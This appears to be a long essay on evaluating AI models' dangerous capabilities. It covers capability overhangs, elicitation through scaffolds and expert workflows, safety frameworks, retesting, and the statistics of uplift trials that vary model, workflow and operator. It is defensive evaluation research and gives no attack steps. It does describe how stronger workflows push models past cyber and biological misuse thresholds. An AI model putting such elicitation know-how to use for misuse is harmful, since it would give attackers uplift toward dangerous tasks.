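The price of a run matters as much as its token count. According to AISI's study of open-weight models, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices. An amateur can already afford a budget that looks generous in a test, and a fixed sum like the $36 that Wei and colleagues gave their imagined attacker will buy more tokens as prices fall.

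### The overhang dispute

A *capability overhang* is a large amount of ability in existing models that nobody has yet drawn out. People who think there is one cite GPT-3. When OpenAI released it, nobody knew most of what users would later get it to do. Developers have since raced to build the next model and spent comparatively little effort exploring the last one. In three years, people will know much more about prompting, tools and combining agents than today's testers do, so the testers' inability to name a specific improvement now is weak evidence that none will appear. If this is right, a model that reaches a danger threshold in a test may have been well past it for some time.

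Skeptics reply that skilled people have looked hard and found little. METR's work on scaffolds for GPT-4 added 8 points, compared with 26 from OpenAI's own post-training. On this view, years of scaffold work gain less than waiting six months for a better model. Developers also now train models extensively on long tasks with tools, and that training brings out much of what a clever scaffold once had to supply. (Some skeptics concede that the arrival of reasoning models revealed a real overhang, though one that took new training to unlock.)

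A fair way to settle the argument would be to run the best model from a year ago in the best workflow available now and see how close it gets to today's models. The evidence so far is mixed. On familiar software bugs, a stronger workflow took Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost to the level that Claude 4 Sonnet reached in a weaker one. The older model therefore had a lot of untapped capability, but Claude 4 Sonnet gained little from a stronger workflow. No one has shown that a workflow could have closed the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

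Using more tokens alone seems to give about as much improvement as roughly a year of progress. Going from 2 hours to 14 is a little under three doublings, which would take about 13 months at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, or about 8 months if the pace is 60% faster. At AISI's prices, 50 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $40, which suggests that, at least for cyber tasks, the effect is not too expensive to matter, as some skeptics who accept its approximate size believe.

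Somebody deciding whether to publish weights should also compare the gain from a better workflow with this model's distance from the threshold, rather than with the gain from the next model. If this model is 10 points below the threshold, a workflow that adds 15 points is enough to cross it, even though the next model may well add 50. The skeptics' argument is more reassuring about closed models, because attackers will usually move on to the newer model, which will get its own test and safeguards.

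### Models that outgrow the tests

Forecasting later workflows requires a reliable measurement of what the model can do now, which is getting harder to obtain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One problem is a shortage of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. A model that succeeds on nearly all of them could have a horizon of two days or two months. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

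The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

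These weaknesses are less reassuring than they look. An expert operator can choose a direction and recognize poor work, so a model's low score on such tasks when tested alone may be a poor guide to what the two can do together. The score might also be low partly because the test didn't elicit the model's full ability. A cautious tester could assume that, with better elicitation, a model would handle judgment-heavy work as well as it now handles coding. That gives a rough upper limit, although nobody knows how well skill carries over from one kind of work to the other.

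The trend is more robust than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Forecasters can tolerate that error, but a developer comparing one model with one threshold may not be able to, since half a level of safety margin on METR's 2024 scale only doubles the horizon.

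### What the rules require

Company safety frameworks mostly let the company decide how to handle later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under those criteria, thresholds should include a safety margin, and companies should update their precautions when scaffolding improves, "even if model capabilities remain constant".

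The median framework scored 18% overall, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk treatment, which covers precautions and continuous monitoring, the median was 21%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point would have scored 54%. The median for risk analysis, which covers how companies set thresholds, was 17%. These are grades for written promises, and a company may do more in practice than it has promised. Still, many of the promises contain phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a vague promise to retest is hard to violate.

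Some of these grades are now out of date. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) cites a version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026.

The EU's code is more specific. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to match likely misusers and the expected use. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it also calls for methods that are at least state-of-the-art and "minimize under-elicitation and model deception". Examples of suitable measures include fine-tuning the model and changing the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and the computing power available during use. A company that tested a model only in a chat window would struggle to meet this standard if likely misusers had coding agents. A test that matched misusers' abilities in January may no longer match them in June if somebody has published a better workflow since then.

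METR (2025) drafted a sample company framework based on the code. The framework includes safety margins and sets trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations throughout development and deployment. This is a sensible reading of the code, because a single evaluation before release could not account for later changes in the standard.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026. Under that power, the Commission can demand information, request access to models, and order recalls. A recall could stop a company from distributing an open-weight model further, but it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

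The strictest duties may also miss some of the models for which later workflows matter most. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's drafters said they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, since the Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the most advanced models in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months. If regulators followed the drafters' reading strictly, a model that far behind could fall outside the rules at release and become dangerous later through better workflows.

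### Margins and retesting

A wider safety margin is the one remedy that still works when a developer is about to publish weights, because it applies before release, but its size is hard to choose. AISI's sevenfold increase from extra tokens equals about 1.4 levels on METR's 2024 scale, where each level is a fourfold increase. A 2.3-fold error in the human task times adds another 0.6. Together these make two levels, or a factor of 16, so a developer would have to treat a model with a measured horizon of 15 minutes as if it could do four-hour tasks. Even that margin leaves no room for new workflows. The figures come from different sets of tasks and the errors might not all point the same way, but a margin that wide would flag many harmless models.

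Testers can make the margin smaller by measuring more. If they keep raising the token budget until the curve flattens, they no longer need to allow for tokens separately. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for this purpose, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Testers must still allow for workflows that don't exist yet, and no one has a good way to estimate how large that allowance should be.

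Retesting on a schedule replaces some of that guesswork with measurement. The computing need not cost much, since ten attempts at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 would come to about $850, but the staff to build and check an up-to-date workflow would cost far more. The main objection is that the results arrive too late for open weights, though defenders could still use them to decide what to prepare for. For closed models, a fixed interval is a guess about how fast workflows improve, and that pace may be changing. Cotra argues that AI has already made progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. If outsiders get similar help in building scaffolds, workflows will improve more in six months than they used to.

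Retesting after a new workflow or an incident focuses effort where something has changed, but new workflows can be hard to notice. Analysts learned how VoidLink's developer worked only because the developer left a directory open, and a skilled attacker with a private workflow would not trigger a retest. An incident is a more reliable signal, but it comes after the harm. Public workflows are easier to notice but too numerous to evaluate fully, and most general scaffolds change a model's results by only a few points. A lighter test, of the kind in METR's sample framework, could pick out the few that deserve a full evaluation.

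For open-weight models, the best time to retest is before the weights are public. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model. A developer could instead serve the model from its own computers for several months, see which workflows outsiders build around it, and test it again with the best of those workflows. Competitors might publish first, which gives developers a reason to keep the wait short. The delay also wouldn't reveal what outsiders could achieve by fine-tuning the weights, so the developer would still have to test fine-tuning in-house.

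## Designing a test that varies model, workflow and operator

When a retest gives a higher score, the developer needs a test that varies the model, the workflow and the operator separately to find out which caused the increase. No public study appears to have varied all three, but published work contains many of the parts needed to design such a test.

Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to such a test. They argue that safety testing should measure uplift on harmful tasks, which they call *harmful capability uplift*, and recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything. Suppose people with ordinary tools succeed 10% of the time, and the model succeeds 30% of the time both alone and with people. The uplift ratio is 3, but people with the model do no better than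 the model alone, so somebody with less skill might do just as well.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to vary whatever is most likely to increase harm, including the scaffold, the computing power, fine-tuning and the participants' experience with the model. They don't work out how to combine these in one experiment.

Researchers have already varied model and workflow together in tests of agents working without people. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) removes parts of a harness to see which ones the agent needs, then gives the agent inconsistent information, then replaces the model. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) compares two ways of repairing faulty programs for specialized chips, each with two models. The better method led by 22.2 percentage points with one model and 18.5 with the other, so the interaction between method and model was 3.7 points.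 These figures are consistent with a set of 27 tasks, in which case the interaction would equal a single task.

The design below adds people to a grid of this kind. The three conditions and the idea of varying the scaffold come from Vaccaro and colleagues. The design also makes three untested additions: it treats an expert's written workflow as a separate factor, runs the unaided models first, and uses those results to decide where to put people.

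### From a profile to a trial

The test starts with a profile of the misuser detailed enough to recruit participants from. The profile should cover the differences between actors that the AI Security Institute lists, such as skill at elicitation, and set a limit on time and money. For example, it might describe a working programmer with no security training, 200 hours and $1,000. The institute estimates that a run of Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs $85, so $1,000 buys 11 attempts, and the test should count how often such a person succeeds within them. A separate profile might describe a security specialist with a larger budget.

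Each profile needs its own group of participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that a very mixed group requires a much larger sample, and expects most such studies to use college students, who tend to be motivated and to know AI tools already. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring experience with AI separately from expertise in the field, since a person can have one without the other.

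Next, the evaluators fix a small set of workflows. Three are enough to start with:

- a plain agent that receives a short description of the goal
- the best general scaffold the evaluators can build
- a specification-driven workflow written by a domain expert

All three workflows should have the same token budget, or the comparison will confuse the effect of expertise with the effect of extra computing. The expert should finish the workflow before seeing how any model does on the test tasks. Because some scaffolds help one model and hinder another, the evaluators should spend equal time adapting each workflow to each model, using separate practice tasks. Ideally, a second expert would independently write another version of the expert workflow, since one person's specification may be unusually good or bad.

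The evaluators then run every model in every workflow with nobody directing it. Here are invented success rates for a harmless stand-in task:

| Workflow | Model already public | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 2% | 5% |
| Best general scaffold | 4% | 12% |
| Expert's workflow | 6% | 40% |

Each of these six combinations needs many runs, because a developer needs to know how often each one succeeds. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) spreads 144 runs over 144 different configurations. That design estimates broad effects efficiently, but one run provides almost no evidence of how often a given combination succeeds.

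Suppose the developer's threshold for extra precautions is 25%. The new model has already crossed it in the expert's workflow, and showing this doesn't require a trial with people, because anyone who obtained the workflow could start it. A trial would be more useful for the plain agent, whose 5% result might rise above the threshold if a person spent 200 hours directing it.

At least one group of specialists should take part whatever the results of the unaided runs, because a model might fail on its own in all three workflows and still succeed with a specialist who notices each mistake.

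With two models, three workflows and two kinds of operator, plus a group of each kind without AI, a full trial would need 14 groups of people. Five would answer the main questions:

| Operator | Model | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | None | Their usual tools |
| Novices | New | Plain agent |
| Novices | New | Expert's workflow |
| Specialists | New | Expert's workflow, which they may revise |
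| Specialists | Already public | Expert's workflow, which they may revise |

Comparing the novice groups shows how much the new model adds and how much of an expert's knowledge a novice can use once it is written down. The specialists all have AI, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, because many skilled people now refuse to work without it. Their results show what the new model adds to one already available.

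Researchers can randomly assign models and workflows but not experience, so the comparison between novices and specialists is weaker. Specialists may also differ from novices in age, patience or motivation.

Leaving out combinations makes this a *fractional* design, in which some interactions are impossible to estimate. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* says that researchers usually have to choose between testing several things efficiently, detecting an interaction and finding the best combination, because each aim needs its own sample size and analysis. It also recommends stating which effect the trial estimates. For example, a new model's effect averaged over the plain and expert workflows would be its effect in a world where half of all misusers had the expert's workflow.

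### How many people it takes

Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and the evaluators want to detect a rise to 10%. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. With 5% and 10%, the answer is about 430 people per arm, or 860 in total. Only about 65 of them would be expected to succeed.

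Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* why an interaction is harder to detect. If the outcome has a standard deviation of σ within each group, a simple comparison of two halves of N people has a standard error of 2σ/√N. To estimate an interaction, researchers split the same people into four groups and subtract one difference from another. Each group is half as large and there are four sources of error instead of two, so the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N. Bringing it back down to 2σ/√N takes four times as many people. An interaction of 5 percentage points therefore needs about 3,450 people if the outcomes vary as much as in the simple trial.

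Outcomes usually vary more as success rates rise toward 50%. If the four groups succeed 5%, 10%, 10% and 20% of the time, the interaction is still 5 points, but detecting it takes about 4,900 people.

Gelman's "16 times" applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which he considers a reasonable default. A trial with 80% power for the main effect then has only 10% power for the interaction. If it does find a significant interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same steep increase, with the required total sample rising from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction falls from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations.

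Large interactions require much smaller samples to detect. Detecting the 20-point interaction between workflow and operator in the photo-sharing example would take about 150 people in each of four groups. The 30-point interaction between model and workflow in the attribution example would take about 53 runs per combination and no human participants.

Evaluators can also use a smaller sample if they grade outcomes instead of recording only success or failure. Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011), in *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, reanalyzed a trial of 9,554 people with head injuries, in which the treatment was known to increase deaths. The effect was not significant when they reduced a five-level outcome scale to "favorable" and "unfavorable" (P = 0.096), but it was highly significant when they used four levels (P = 0.0007). The gain was unusually large because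 most of the harm was at one end of the scale. According to *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome*, earlier trials found that graded outcomes could cut the required sample by up to 40%.

| What the trial should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 5% to 10% success | 430 | 860 |
| The same, if a graded outcome saves 40% | 260 | 520 |
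| Interaction of 5 points, equal variation in all groups | 860 | 3,450 |
| The same, if a graded outcome saves 40% | 520 | 2,070 |
| Difference of 0.3 standard deviations on a graded score | 175 | 350 |
| Interaction of 0.3 standard deviations on a graded score | 350 | 1,400 |

Time to completion is most useful when many people finish. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant for time taken (P = 0.02) but not for success rate. Completion times were uninformative for the full sequence because almost nobody finished it. Graded scores capture partial progress, but a person who completes four steps out of five has still produced nothing dangerous, so evaluators should report full success as well.

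Published advice conflicts on how strict the statistical test should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, to prevent false positives from setting precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 5% threshold but ask for 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Detecting the rise from 5% to 10% takes between 700 and 750 people per arm under either recommendation, and about 1,090 under both. Power matters more than the stricter threshold when a release depends on the result.

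Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. With a baseline success rate of 5%, detecting that increase takes about 76 people per arm at 95% power, which makes the trial nearly the size of Active Site's. But such a trial would usually miss a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were attempting misuse. With a baseline of 1%, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 470 people per arm. It is safer to set the smallest worrying effect in percentage points, for a stated number of likely misusers.

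### What to report

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and only one released its data. The list includes two uplift ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons: 2.1 from the report on that model and 1.5 from a later report. Without the sample sizes, a reader can't tell whether chance explains the difference.

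A useful report on a test of model, workflow and operator would include at least the following:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model version | A company can change a model without changing its name, and a result applies only to the version tested. |
| Full description of the scaffold | A fault in how it returns errors can look like a lack of ability in the model. |
| Specifications supplied | Readers need to see how much of the problem the evaluators solved in advance. |
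| Expert hours | They show how scarce the necessary skill is. Hours spent writing a workflow occur once, while hours spent directing it recur with every use. |
| Token budget | A score that was still rising when the tokens ran out is only a lower limit. |
| Cost per success | An expensive workflow can be the cheaper one overall. At $10 a run and 5% success, each success costs $200. At $50 a run and 50% success, it costs $100. |
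| Number of repeats | If the true success rate is 10%, ten runs will all fail about a third of the time. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 60 failures in a row. |

The test should treat the provider and settings as part of the model version. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, notes that two services offering the same model may add different instructions or handle long inputs differently.

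Sixty runs on one task show how reliable the system is on that task, but not on others.

When people take part in a test, the report should describe them too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, covers participants' recruitment, education and previous experience. It also calls for a plain statement of what the study was too small to show. That would have helped readers of several trials in Vaccaro and colleagues' list, some of which had 8 or 10 people per group.

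### Expense

The most obvious objection is cost. Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would cost nearly $11 million, and detecting an interaction of the same size about $43 million. No developer is likely to spend that on each new model.

The unaided runs come first because they cost less than trials with people. Sixty runs in each of the six combinations would cost about $31,000 at $85 a run, plus the time of the people who build the workflows. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first developer trial, an eight-hour task would cost $1,200 per person, or about $1 million for 860 people. That estimate is for trials on a computer, which are much cheaper than laboratory trials.

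A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes an even cheaper study, in which engineers with the latest AI would work through 50 tasks averaging an hour each. It would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times that with specialists. The cost is low partly because the study would estimate how long each task takes without AI instead of measuring it. Any error in those estimates would carry over into the uplift estimate. But if the tasks stay the same from one model to the next, so do the errors, which makes the method better at tracking changes in uplift between models than at measuring the uplift from any one model.

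None of this makes small interactions practical to detect. Evaluators can look for large ones and report wide uncertainty for the rest. Gelman gives the same advice to researchers whose studies can barely detect a main effect.

### Publishing a workflow that works

A report that meets the requirements listed above could give readers instructions for misuse. Publishing a workflow specification that raises a model's success rate on a dangerous kind of task from 5% to 40% may do more harm than releasing the model.

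They can separate what the public needs from what a checker needs. The public can see the success rates, the budgets, the expert hours and a general description of the workflow, while the specification itself goes to a government institute. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes run a secure registry where independent reviewers examine the methods before data collection begins. Active Site took a related precaution. According to Hong and colleagues, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorized it. (Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board, so it was not fully independent.)

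Outsiders can't reproduce a result if the workflow is secret. *Principles and Guidelines* treats independent verification as stronger evidence than the researchers' own disclosure. A second institute could provide that verification by rerunning the sealed workflow on the same model and publishing only whether the scores agreed.

### Tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Performance on a harmless task may not predict performance on a dangerous one. If building an ordinary server tool takes less secrecy, improvisation or specialist knowledge than building malware, the success rates and workflow effect measured on the server tool could be misleading.

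Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by features such as its complexity, the expertise it needs and how easily others could detect it, then calculating how similar two tasks are. Before using a stand-in task to estimate uplift on the task of concern, researchers would check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their worked example, a biology stand-in gets a similarity score of 0.78 and an 88% chance of being a valid predictor. They assumed the parameters behind that 88% for illustration, so it isn't evidence about any real task.

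Their standard for a valid predictor also needs tightening. They suggest in one place that the predictor should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25. That corresponds to explaining only about 6% of the variation, which is too little for a developer to base a release on.

In practice, evaluators can respond by using several stand-in tasks that differ in known ways. If the expert's workflow helps greatly on all of them, it probably helps on the dangerous task too, even if the exact success rate remains unknown. If it helps on only one, evaluators can't yet generalize. This approach makes the publication problem worse, because the more closely a stand-in resembles the dangerous task, the more useful its workflow would be to an attacker.

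### Models replaced before the trial ends

Developers may release several models during a trial, as they did during Active Site's. Giving participants each new model is realistic but makes it harder to attribute the result to a particular one. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version, which makes it clear which model was tested, though that model may be out of date by the time people read the result.

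Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict the uplift from new models. Researchers would fit an equation relating models' benchmark scores to their measured uplift, estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run another human trial only as a spot check or if the prediction crossed a threshold. The idea is sound, but there is very little data to fit the equation to. The nine evaluations they list used different tasks and measures, and several reported no usable figure.

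The three-factor design could supply better data, because the tasks, workflows and participant profiles can stay the same while the model changes. When a new model appears, evaluators rerun the unaided grid in a few days and compare it with the grid for the model used in the last human trial. If the new model does about as well in every workflow, the old trial is still a reasonable guide. If the plain agent's success rate has jumped, say from 5% to 30%, the developer should treat the old trial's uplift figure as too low until new participants have worked with the new model.
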